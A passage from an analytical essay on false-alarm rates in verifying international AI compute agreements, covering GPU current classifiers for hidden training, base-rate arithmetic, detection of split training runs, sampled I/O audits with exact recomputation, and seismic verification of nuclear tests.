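A classifier can score well in a test by recognising runs from its training data. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari never put windows from the same run in both the training data and the test data. They also left one GPU model at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. The classifier was 100% accurate on eight of the nine GPU models and at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth, the B200.

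These results are better than the 98.2% headline figure, probably because that figure covers almost all the runs, including 421 that the researchers had deliberately disguised, while the hardware test used ordinary workloads, many of which the classifier had been trained on using data from other chips. Classifiers trained on data from a single GPU model did worse, and those trained on consumer chips were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. So a verifier needs examples from many kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every kind.

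Gargiulo and Kulp instead left entire model families out of the training data. For example, their classifier was tested on Llama without having been trained on any version of it. But every recording came from the same chip, so the experiment cannot show how well the method transfers to another one.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the approach again with the same type of chip and probe. His slightly simplified version of Gargiulo and Kulp's method reached 90.8% accuracy on their recordings. He then applied two classifiers built to their recipe to new recordings of a small language model. One had been trained only on ordinary recordings, and the other had also been trained on recordings of disguised training. The second classifier caught all three of his hidden training runs, while the first missed one. But the second also flagged 100% of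 the windows in which the model was processing prompts, which is ordinary inference, compared with 2.4% for the first. Neither flagged any window in which the model was generating text.

The better detector of hidden training would therefore raise no false alarms at a site that only generated text but would raise them constantly at a site that only read prompts, and some operators do run the two stages on separate servers. A false-alarm rate applies only to the mix of permitted work on which it was measured. The result may be less bad for realistic models, since Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the smallest that Gargiulo and Kulp used, and all 170 prompt-reading windows came from a single run.

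Prompt reading can be mistaken for training because both involve a lot of calculation for each piece of data fetched from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range of training. Their classifier therefore also uses how the readings change over time.

Both studies also found that detection falls for some disguised workloads. It fell to 43% in the worst case in the first study and to 48–88% in the second, when the classifier had not been trained on that kind of disguise.

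### The published precision at a realistic base rate

Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, both per window, and a precision of 97.4%. Precision depends on the base rate, so 97.4% is not necessarily the chance that an alarm at a real data centre would be right. We can use the three figures to calculate the base rate behind the reported precision.

With a precision of 97.4%, the odds that an alarm is right are about 37 to 1. An alarm is 98.9 / 3.06 = 32.3 times as likely in a training window as in any other. By Bayes' theorem, the odds before the alarm must have been about 37.3 / 32.3, or 1.15 to 1, so about 54% of the test windows were training. Working from the published accuracy instead gives 65%, and the gap may come from averaging over several rounds of testing. Both estimates put the share of training windows at no less than half. That is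 sensible for building a classifier, which needs plenty of examples of both kinds, but a site that had declared only inference would have a very different mix.

If we keep the two error rates and change only the base rate, 100,000 windows give the following results.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 53,400 | 1,410 | 97% |
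| 10% | 9,890 | 2,750 | 78% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,030 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,060 | 3% |

The last row is probably closest to what a verifier would face. In the earlier example, one site in 200 cheated in a given year, and its run took 58 days. Even if every chip at that site trained throughout the 58 days, 0.08% of the year's windows across the 200 sites would contain training. For the 1% row to apply, about one site in 16 would have to cheat each year.

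Accuracy is even less informative here. At a base rate of 0.1%, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 96.9% for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The problem is familiar in computer security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 100 harmless cases for every attack, in which a detector's ROC curve looks excellent but its precision is too low for many practical uses. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1% per window for half of the alarms to be right.

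Each chip also produces 2,880 windows a day, so a rate of 3.06% means about 88 false alarms per chip per day. Waiting for repeated alarms, as with the power meter, would help only if the false alarms are not concentrated in a few permitted runs. The test produced roughly 280 to 370 false alarms, about the number of windows in 15 to 20 complete runs. They may have been scattered over hundreds of runs, in which case waiting would filter them out. Or the classifier may have consistently mistaken 15 to 20 of the 537 permitted runs for training, much as one classifier in Kimpson's test mistook every prompt-reading window.

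### What zero false alarms can prove

To catch more of the disguised training, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the brief dip in current during an optimiser update. When the classifier labels a recording as inference, the rule changes the label to training if the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of slow fluctuations. They set the depth threshold as low as possible without flagging any of their 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work. With the rule, their classifier caught at least 98% of even the hardest disguised workloads.

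Suppose that somebody had fixed the threshold first, then made 420 new recordings of permitted work and got no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is F and the recordings are independent, the chance of this is (1 − F)^420. It is 66% when F is 0.1%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. When F is 0.7%, it is only about 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for the highest rate that is still compatible with zero events in n cases, at 95% confidence:

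highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 420 cases this is 0.71%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains a quick approximation, 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. Carter and Woolson, writing about small drug trials, warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in the trial was harmed. The same caution applies here, because a chip produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, so a rate of 0.71% would mean about 120 false alarms per chip per day. Even if the detector caught all training, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be only 12%.

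The evidence is weaker than this, because Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold using the same 420 recordings. Even a useless rule would have produced no false alarms with a high enough threshold. Arp and colleagues list this way of choosing a threshold among the common causes of over-optimistic results. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their choice of threshold guaranteed the zero, and in an appendix they report a fairer test, in which they set the threshold on some of the recordings and counted false alarms on the others. The rule then added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the classifier trained only on ordinary recordings, 2.5 points to that of the classifier tested on unfamiliar disguises, and 1.4 points to that of the classifier tested on unfamiliar models.

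These add to the false alarms that the classifier raises without the rule. Its 97% accuracy only loosely limits how many of those there are. About 28 of the 930 recordings were misclassified, but all of them could be missed training runs, or inference mistaken for non-AI work, rather than false alarms. The false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 28 in 420, or about 7%.

Two of the three added rates are well above 0.71%, probably because the recordings are not independent. The 420 recordings cover 42 workloads, each recorded ten times, and a workload that sets off the rule once will probably do so nearly every time. If all ten recordings of a workload always gave the same result, the sample would contain only 42 independent cases, and the highest compatible rate would be 6.9%. Recording new kinds of permitted work would improve this, but another thousand recordings of the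 same 42 workloads would hardly help.

A test that runs continuously has the same problem, except that its sample is measured in hours instead of recordings. Kimpson built a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything different. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong. It raised no false alarms in 28 minutes of text generation, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. It raised one in 8.35 hours on an idle chip. By the rule of three, a verifier who wants to show that a chip raises no more than one false alarm a year needs three chip-years without any. About 1,100 chips could supply that in a day, but the result would be of little use if they were all running the same program.

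A monitor can also raise no false alarms because its threshold is too high. Kimpson built another version that learned only from text generation, but he included an idle chip in the recordings that set its threshold. The idle recordings received such high anomaly scores that the threshold rose above the scores of real training. This version raised no false alarms on text generation or idling, but it missed all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test. The version with complete recordings detected all 188. Kimpson recommends checking a monitor with known examples of training. The faulty version flagged 0.17% of such windows, and the working one flagged all of them. A claim of zero false alarms therefore means little unless it comes with a detection rate at the same threshold.

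### Should a regulator set a lower threshold?

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. They suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would want a low threshold to catch every run, even if that means more false alarms, while a cloud provider would want a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

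This is plausible if the only important difference is that the regulator loses more from a miss. But the threshold that minimises expected loss depends on the base rate and the losses from a miss and a false alarm, and differences in these three can cancel out (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). A regulator loses more from a miss, but it may also have a lower base rate and lose more from a false alarm. The invented figures below show how this can change the answer. The last column is the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed to minimise expected loss.

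| Who receives the alarm, and what follows | Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, a question to the customer | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Regulator, a confidential request for logs | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Regulator, an unscheduled inspection | 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| Regulator, a public accusation against a state | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

Rahman and Tajdari's suggestion holds when the alarm leads only to a request for logs. For the inspection, the regulator and the provider need about equally strong evidence, and for the accusation, the regulator needs evidence ten times as strong as the provider does. If violations are ten times rarer for the regulator, it should choose a lower threshold than the provider only when the harm of a miss, relative to that of a false alarm, is more than ten times as great for the regulator as for the provider.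 That may well be true of a domestic regulator, which can question a company with little trouble. It is less likely for an international body whose alarms one government will use against another, unless the agreement keeps the first response to an alarm small.

The classifier's probability also has to be adjusted for how common training is. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they built the classifier, so an output of 99% is roughly the probability of training if the two are equally common. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 99. At a base rate of 0.1%, the chance that the window really is training is only 9%.

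Permitted runs that look like training may also keep the evidence too weak for a public accusation. If the classifier consistently mistakes about 3% of permitted runs for training, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 33, which is enough for an inspection in the table above but not for an accusation.

A regulator does not need a low threshold for each window to catch every run. A run on 5,000 chips for 58 days produces about 835 million windows, so a strict threshold that missed half of them would still raise more than 400 million alarms. A run would escape only if its disguise worked in nearly all the windows. A lower threshold would help catch such a run only if the disguised windows still looked more like training than permitted work does.

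## Network traffic and sampled audits

Power meters and chip sensors each observe one place, so an operator could try to hide a large training run by splitting it between several accounts or data centres. Cloud companies can use network data to look for groups of jobs that together resemble one big run. This would probably flag most large customers, so it is more useful for deciding whom to question than for identifying violators. A verifier can also record fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre and later ask the operator to account for a random sample. This could produce very few false alarms, but only if honest operators can reproduce their own computations almost perfectly.

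### Finding the parts of a split training run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this tactic to splitting a large bank transfer into smaller ones that stay below a reporting limit. A customer might run the parts one after another, each continuing from the parameters the previous one produced. Or it might run them at the same time in different data centres, which then have to exchange updates.

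Their method uses records that cloud companies mostly keep already: how much hardware a customer rented and for how long, how fast its servers exchanged data, and how much data went in and out. The companies also know who their customers are. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, and assume these companies will report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Nobody inspects the customer's code or data. The method has four steps.

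1. The company sorts each job. If the customer declared it as training, it counts as training. Otherwise, the company compares the job's total compute, its compute per second and the bandwidth between its servers with a threshold for each. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above at least one as "potentially training". The company ignores the rest.
2. For every possible time interval, the company adds up the compute of one customer's remaining jobs that ran one after another.
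3. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and for combinations of the two.
4. If any total exceeds the legal limit, or if the total divided by the time exceeds a speed limit, somebody inspects the customer.

The legal limit in their example is 10^26 operations, from a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 for the first step, because a violator could build a large run out of many small ones. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would take at least three or four years.

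This would be hard to evade. A customer can add fake traffic or useless calculations to make a training job look like something else, but that cannot reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth the training needs. The main exception would be a run whose parts train almost independently and are combined only at the end, but researchers have tried this only at a much smaller scale.

But this argument covers only missed violations, and the same thresholds would flag a lot of permitted work. Spreading 10^26 operations over three or four years gives about 10^18 a second, which takes 2,000 to 2,600 chips at the speed assumed earlier. A customer running a chatbot on that many chips would exceed the speed limit on the first day and qualify for an inspection, even though it had trained nothing. Even a 500-chip chatbot would count as potentially training after 58 days, when its total passed 10^24 operations.

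The method also adds up work that does not go into a single model. A laboratory that trains 100 unrelated models with 10^24 operations each reaches the same total as one that trains a single model with 10^26. The cloud company cannot tell the difference from its records, because they do not show whether each job started from the previous job's parameters.

Ordinary data transfers could make separate jobs look connected. Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in its training, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a 1-terabyte model and 100,000 updates, a thousandfold reduction gives 100 terabytes. A company that backed up a petabyte of files to another site would transfer ten times that amount, and one that kept a busy database synchronised between two sites might eventually reach the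 threshold. Seferis and Fist expect the exchanges in a split training run to stand out because they happen at regular intervals, but most backups also run at regular intervals.

Permitted training at several sites is even harder to distinguish from prohibited training, because both exchange the same kind of data for the same reason. Suppose a customer trains a model across two sites with 10^25 operations, which is well below the limit. If the same sites also run a large chatbot, the method could add the chatbot's operations to those used for training and get a total above the limit.

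Seferis and Fist did not measure a false-alarm rate, and nobody else seems to have published a measurement. They supported the method by working through possible evasions, without running it on real cloud records, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. They would rather make some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run, and they assume inspections will be cheap enough because so few companies can afford frontier training.

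### Two older alarm systems

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the base-rate problem for a small computer network that logs a million events a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten traces, would account for only 20 of those events. A detector that caught all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events would still raise 10 false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms would be wrong. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

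Banks have a similar problem with money laundering. They must report suspicious transactions or risk penalties, but they usually lose little by reporting too many. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of these reports further. Some of the other 90% probably involved real crimes, so they can't all be counted as false alarms.

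The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because an AI regulator would have far fewer cases to investigate. Suppose 100 customers exceed the limits for legitimate reasons and one is hiding a training run. The precision is only about 1%, but a regulator can inspect 101 customers in a year, while a security team cannot investigate 1,000 alarms a day. Mostly the same customers would exceed the limits every year, so the regulator could learn their usual work and concentrate on changes.

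The AI verifier is worse off in other respects. Security teams and police see plenty of real cases and can learn which alarms deserve attention, but a verifier may never see a confirmed violation. A bank's report is confidential, and most customers never find out about it, but an inspection of an AI company could expose valuable secrets. If the inspectors come from a rival state, the company's government may refuse to let them in.

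### Auditing a random sample

In a sampled audit, the verifier checks whether the work that the operator declared took place, rather than looking for suspicious patterns. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for recording the evidence. It sits on every cable that connects the chips to the outside world and computes hashes of the data that pass through. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

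The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for a particular piece, the operator cannot substitute different data, because the hash would not match. An optical splitter also gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can check that its secrets are not leaking.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes an audit based on such records, meant for rival states that do not trust each other's hardware. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. The operator labels its records, for instance as a customer's request and the model's reply. The verifier picks some of them at random, and the operator delivers the data to an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. The operator, the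 verifier and a third party each own some of these computers. Each party's computers check the hashes and rerun the declared model on the same request. The computers release a result only if all three sets agree on it.

Monitoring network traffic does not directly detect a secret training run, which could continue for weeks while sending out almost no data. But it would make it hard for the operator to get the finished model out unnoticed, or to claim that the chips were busy answering requests. The verifier would still need to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time, in case the operator left some chips out of its records.

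The sample can be small. If a share p of the records are false, the chance that k randomly chosen records include at least one false one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding a problem if 0.1% of the records are false. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than k. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, of which 3,000 is about one in six million.

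The same formula applies to honest operators if p is the share of true records that fail the check for an innocent reason. The table gives the chance that at least one sampled record fails.

| Records checked | 0.1% of records fail | 0.01% fail | One in a million fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1.0% |

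If 0.1% of an honest operator's records fail, a verifier who counts any failure as an alarm is as likely to accuse that operator as to catch one that falsifies 0.1% of its records. Even if only one honest record in a million failed, a site checked 3,000 times a day would have about 1.1 failures a year, and 100 such sites would have about 110. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 2% per facility-year would require that no more than about one honest record in 54 million fail.

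### Fault or cheating?

Under Cankaya's proposal, an operator fails the audit outright if it cannot produce the requested data or if the data do not match the hash. A recomputation that gives a different reply is harder to interpret. The operator may have used a different model or hidden extra work among the declared requests. But a technician may also have updated some software without recording it, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the verifier's own program may have a bug.

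Repeating the calculation helps with some of these mismatches. If a random fault affected the verifier's computer, the second attempt will match the record. But if the fault affected the operator's chip when it first answered the request, the record permanently contains the wrong reply, and every correct recomputation will differ from it.

Hardware faults are common in large clusters. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. From this, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day. These failures stop the work, so they would mostly cut replies short. Nobody has an estimate here for faults that silently change a reply, which are the ones that would cause a mismatch.

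An operator could send hidden messages by faking failures and choosing where each reply breaks off. At the normal failure rate, however, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, and smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would take millions of years. The verifier can therefore ignore a normal number of interrupted replies and investigate only if the number rises sharply.

Cankaya warns that if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation, "the agreement will quickly collapse under false positives". But if operators know that the verifier will accept a malfunction as an excuse, they have less reason to comply. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system before it goes into use, to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. Cankaya also recommends that the parties agree on an investigation procedure that reliably attributes each mismatch to either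 error or malice, but does not explain how it would work and lists this among the open questions.

### How often does honest recomputation fail?

The most common innocent cause of a mismatch is probably rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip performs huge numbers of additions in parallel, and a tiny difference can change the model's next word and then everything that follows.

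*LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make replies repeatable, describes how the same prompt can produce different replies with the same settings and hardware, an effect many users have noticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different replies to one prompt sent 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation is predictable. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Users cannot see the batch size, but the operator can record it. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the following were the same:

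- the model of chip
- the software versions
- the AI model's exact parameters
- the way the operator divided the work among chips
- the batch size

The only truly random differences came from a few programs in which parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. An operator can usually avoid these programs.

Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier would not need the same hardware as the operator. In a test on one component of a small language model, the software correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. This shows that exact recomputation is possible, but it does not measure the false-alarm rate, because the values came from the same kind of calculation under controlled conditions, while the failures that matter are unusual events in months of normal operation. By the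 rule of three, a verifier would need about 160 million honest checks without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 54 million. With 3,000 checks a day at each of 100 sites, that would take a year and a half.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) separately tested programs that convert text into lists of numbers for search, and its measurements mostly agree with Cankaya's. Repeated runs gave identical results, and changing the batch size or the type of processor usually changed the results slightly. But when one program used a compressed number format, its results also depended on the content of the other inputs in the batch. Cankaya never saw this with language models, so recording the batch size was enough in those experiments. With a format like this, the operator would have to store the whole batch, or honest records would fail checks.

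Exact recomputation can also help explain a mismatch. Cankaya found that a major update to Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. An operator who forgot to record such an update would fail practically every check from that day on, which would look like large-scale cheating. But the verifier could repeat the checks with the new version. If every record then matched to the last bit, the update would explain the failures, because so many exact matches could hardly be a coincidence. The verifier still wouldn't know whether the operator forgot to report the update or hid it on purpose.

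If the verifier does not know the exact conditions, it has to allow for some differences. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well one method of doing this works. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each partly at random. When the operator and the verifier use the same random numbers, an honest recomputation produces the same token more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the method measures how strongly the verifier's calculation favoured its own token over the operator's. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so it produces small gaps, whereas a different model also produces larger ones. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

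The researchers tested three language models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates up to 1% per group of tokens, scaled so that a perfect test scores 1. The method scored above 0.999 with 300 tokens when the operator used a cheaper version of the model with heavily compressed parameters. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

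Variation among honest examples sometimes hid the smallest changes. For one of the models, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, or a bug that affected 1% of tokens, when the honest examples came from two types of chip. It detected both when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator. One common software package also differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate reduction in numerical precision did, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. The parties to an agreement would likewise have to decide whether to forbid the package or allow it and accept that the verifier will miss some changes of that size.

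A 1% false-alarm rate is also high for routine use. If the verifier tested 3,000 replies a day separately, an honest operator would fail about 30 tests a day. Pooling each day's replies into one test would reduce this to three or four false alarms a year, but the average might hide a violation that affected only a few replies.

Cankaya and colleagues cite a related test by Rinberg and others with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, without saying whether this is per token or per reply. If it is per reply, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year. If it is per token and the average reply has 600 tokens, they would produce about 180 a day. Even at this setting, an operator could hide roughly 0.1 bits of information in each token by choosing among replies that rounding could explain. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips would leak 40 million bits a second, enough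 to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The main reason for preferring exact recomputation is that it leaves no rounding differences in which to hide information.

### Learning to ignore alarms

The proposed audit is designed to deter an operator that will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. It works if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds what the operator expects to gain from cheating. Cankaya argues that random sampling can achieve this with few resources, because the verifier needs to catch only one instance of cheating.

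Several readers disagreed in the discussion of the proposal. One expected the "inspector agents", AI programs that would check the sampled records for forbidden uses of the model, to produce so many false positives that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to disregard them. Another pointed out that catching one instance is enough only if an alarm really means cheating. Otherwise, the operator does not have to avoid the samples, because it can make its violations resemble the usual false alarms and wait until the verifier has learned to dismiss such alarms.

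Ignoring most alarms could undo most of the benefit of accurate monitoring. If an audit detects 95% of violations but the verifier follows up only one alarm in 20, the verifier acts on fewer than 5% of violations. If 99% of alarms are false, though, it may still be sensible to dismiss each alarm, because doing so minimises expected loss unless a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator that understands this has a reason to cause harmless mismatches on purpose, so that the verifier dismisses real alarms too.

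Cankaya had already answered a related complaint, that exact recomputation would force operators to freeze or re-engineer all of their software. Cankaya replied that inference is normally reproducible under fixed conditions, and that developers have their own reasons to keep it so, because reproducible calculations make training more stable. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Training also makes more use of programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although alternatives exist. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and inspecting finished models until researchers have solved the problem for training. The lack of a solution for training matters less at sites that have declared only inference, because the audit there has to check only inference.

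Reproducibility only partly answers the objection about false alarms. It could make mismatches so rare that the verifier can investigate every one, but it would not make the inspector agents more accurate, because their judgements cannot be checked against an exact answer. The verifier should therefore count the two kinds of alarm separately, so that many mistaken judgements about forbidden uses do not lead people to dismiss a failed recomputation. An agreement that limits only training compute may not need the inspector agents.

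Such an agreement could also tolerate some unexplained mismatches. Suppose 0.1% of honest records fail at random, so a daily audit of 3,000 records finds three failures on average. If the operator diverts 5,000 of its 200,000 chips to a secret training run and falsifies 2.5% of its records to hide this, the average rises to about 78. If the alarm is set at 15 failures, the verifier would almost certainly detect the cheating on the first day, while an honest site would trigger a false alarm about once in 4,000 years. An operator that falsified only 0.1% of its records would usually stay below 15 failures, but it would free only about 200 chips, which would need four years to perform 10^25 operations.

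The tolerance is more dangerous if the agreement also forbids certain uses of a model, because a few requests could then be a serious violation. The tolerance also depends on the honest failure rate, which an operator could increase by choosing software whose results are hard to reproduce. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on a limit for unexplained mismatches and requiring the operator to fix its systems if it exceeds the limit. The verifier could then ask for a remedy without proving that the operator had cheated.

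## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests

No state has yet accused another of breaking an AI agreement based on power-meter readings or network logs, so the error rates in the previous sections come from simulations and small experiments. Seismology has a much longer record, because governments have used it since the 1950s to look for underground nuclear tests. Earthquakes are the main innocent events that can be mistaken for tests. In the 1980s and again in 1997, American officials accused Moscow of probable violations based on seismic evidence that did not hold up. The 1980s mistake is especially relevant to AI because it came largely from a wrong assumption about the seismic signals permitted tests would produce, and more data of the same kind would only have made the accusers more confident.

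### Earthquakes that could pass for tests

An underground explosion pushes outward on the rock in all directions, so it produces mostly P waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction the wave travels. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which causes more sideways shaking and stronger waves along the Earth's surface. To tell the two apart, seismologists can compare an event's P waves with its surface waves and work out its location and depth. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible place for one.

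The remaining events are harder to identify, especially the small ones. Their surface waves may be too weak to measure, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. In 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in the world's continental areas would look just like a deep explosion of about five kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes this estimate.

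Seismology alone could not resolve these alarms, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the sites. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. The next year the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, President Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, described a complete impasse between three and seven. The administration had considered five or six, but he saw no evidence that the Soviet Union would accept that either.

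The benefit of seven inspections a year over three depended on how many earthquakes looked like explosions. Suppose that 25 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union did (an assumed figure) and that one secret test was hidden among them. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they reached the site, three inspections would have a 12% chance of finding it and seven would have a 27% chance. With three secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 30% and 59%. If only five earthquakes looked like explosions, seven inspections would cover every suspicious event, while three would have a 50% chance of finding a single test.

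The number of inspections a verifier needs therefore depends on how many innocent events it cannot rule out, and better seismology would have reduced that number. It also depends on how large a chance of missing a test a government will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both three and seven inspections as political judgements about this remaining uncertainty, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed.

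The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Estimating the size of a test

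In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Neither side had ratified it by the late 1980s, but both considered themselves bound by it. The United States now had to judge how large each Soviet test was rather than whether it had happened.

Seismologists estimate the yield, or explosive energy, from the magnitude of the waves. An increase of one unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. The relationship has the form

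magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

where the logarithm is to base 10. American scientists had worked out A and B mainly from explosions of known yield in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. An explosion there produced larger P waves at distant stations than an identical one in Nevada.

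The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, and one group of seismologists used 0.35. Suppose B is 0.75 (an assumed value, since the official one was secret). Without a correction, the estimated yield would be too high by a factor of

10^(0.35 / 0.75) = 2.9

so a permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. Any Soviet test above about 51 kilotons would, more often than not, appear to break the limit.

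The United States applied a correction, but scientists disagreed about how large it should be. They had no independent measurement of a Soviet yield, so they had to infer the correction from other evidence, such as surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. Among explosions with equally strong surface waves, the Nevada tests had weaker P waves than the Soviet tests, as expected if the rock under Nevada was absorbing P waves. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to increase the correction, and it did so several times in the decade before 1988.

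In 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Critics such as Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failing to account properly for geological differences between the test sites had led to overestimated yields and incorrect claims of cheating.

The Office of Technology Assessment identified two arguments behind the suspicion. The first was that several Soviet tests had larger P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, though this would also be true if the Soviet site transmitted P waves better. The second was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit until then, the later tests must have exceeded it. But yields there had followed a similar pattern before the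 treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

With a correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above that level. With the full 0.35 correction, estimates for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface-wave measurements where available lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. The study concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance, because even a country that never exceeds the limit will sometimes appear to.

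### Random error and bias

Seismologists described their usual method of estimating a test's yield as having a "factor of 2" uncertainty, which means that 95% of the time the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. Most seismologists thought that combining newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5 for Soviet tests near the limit. In Nevada, where they could check their estimates against known yields, the factor was 1.3.

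These errors multiply the yield rather than add to it, so the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. If the uncertainty is a factor of 2 at 95% confidence, the curve's standard deviation is ln(2) / 1.96 = 0.35. The estimate for a 120-kiloton test exceeds 150 kilotons if the random error in the logarithm is more than ln(150 / 120) = 0.22, or 0.63 standard deviations, which happens 26% of the time.

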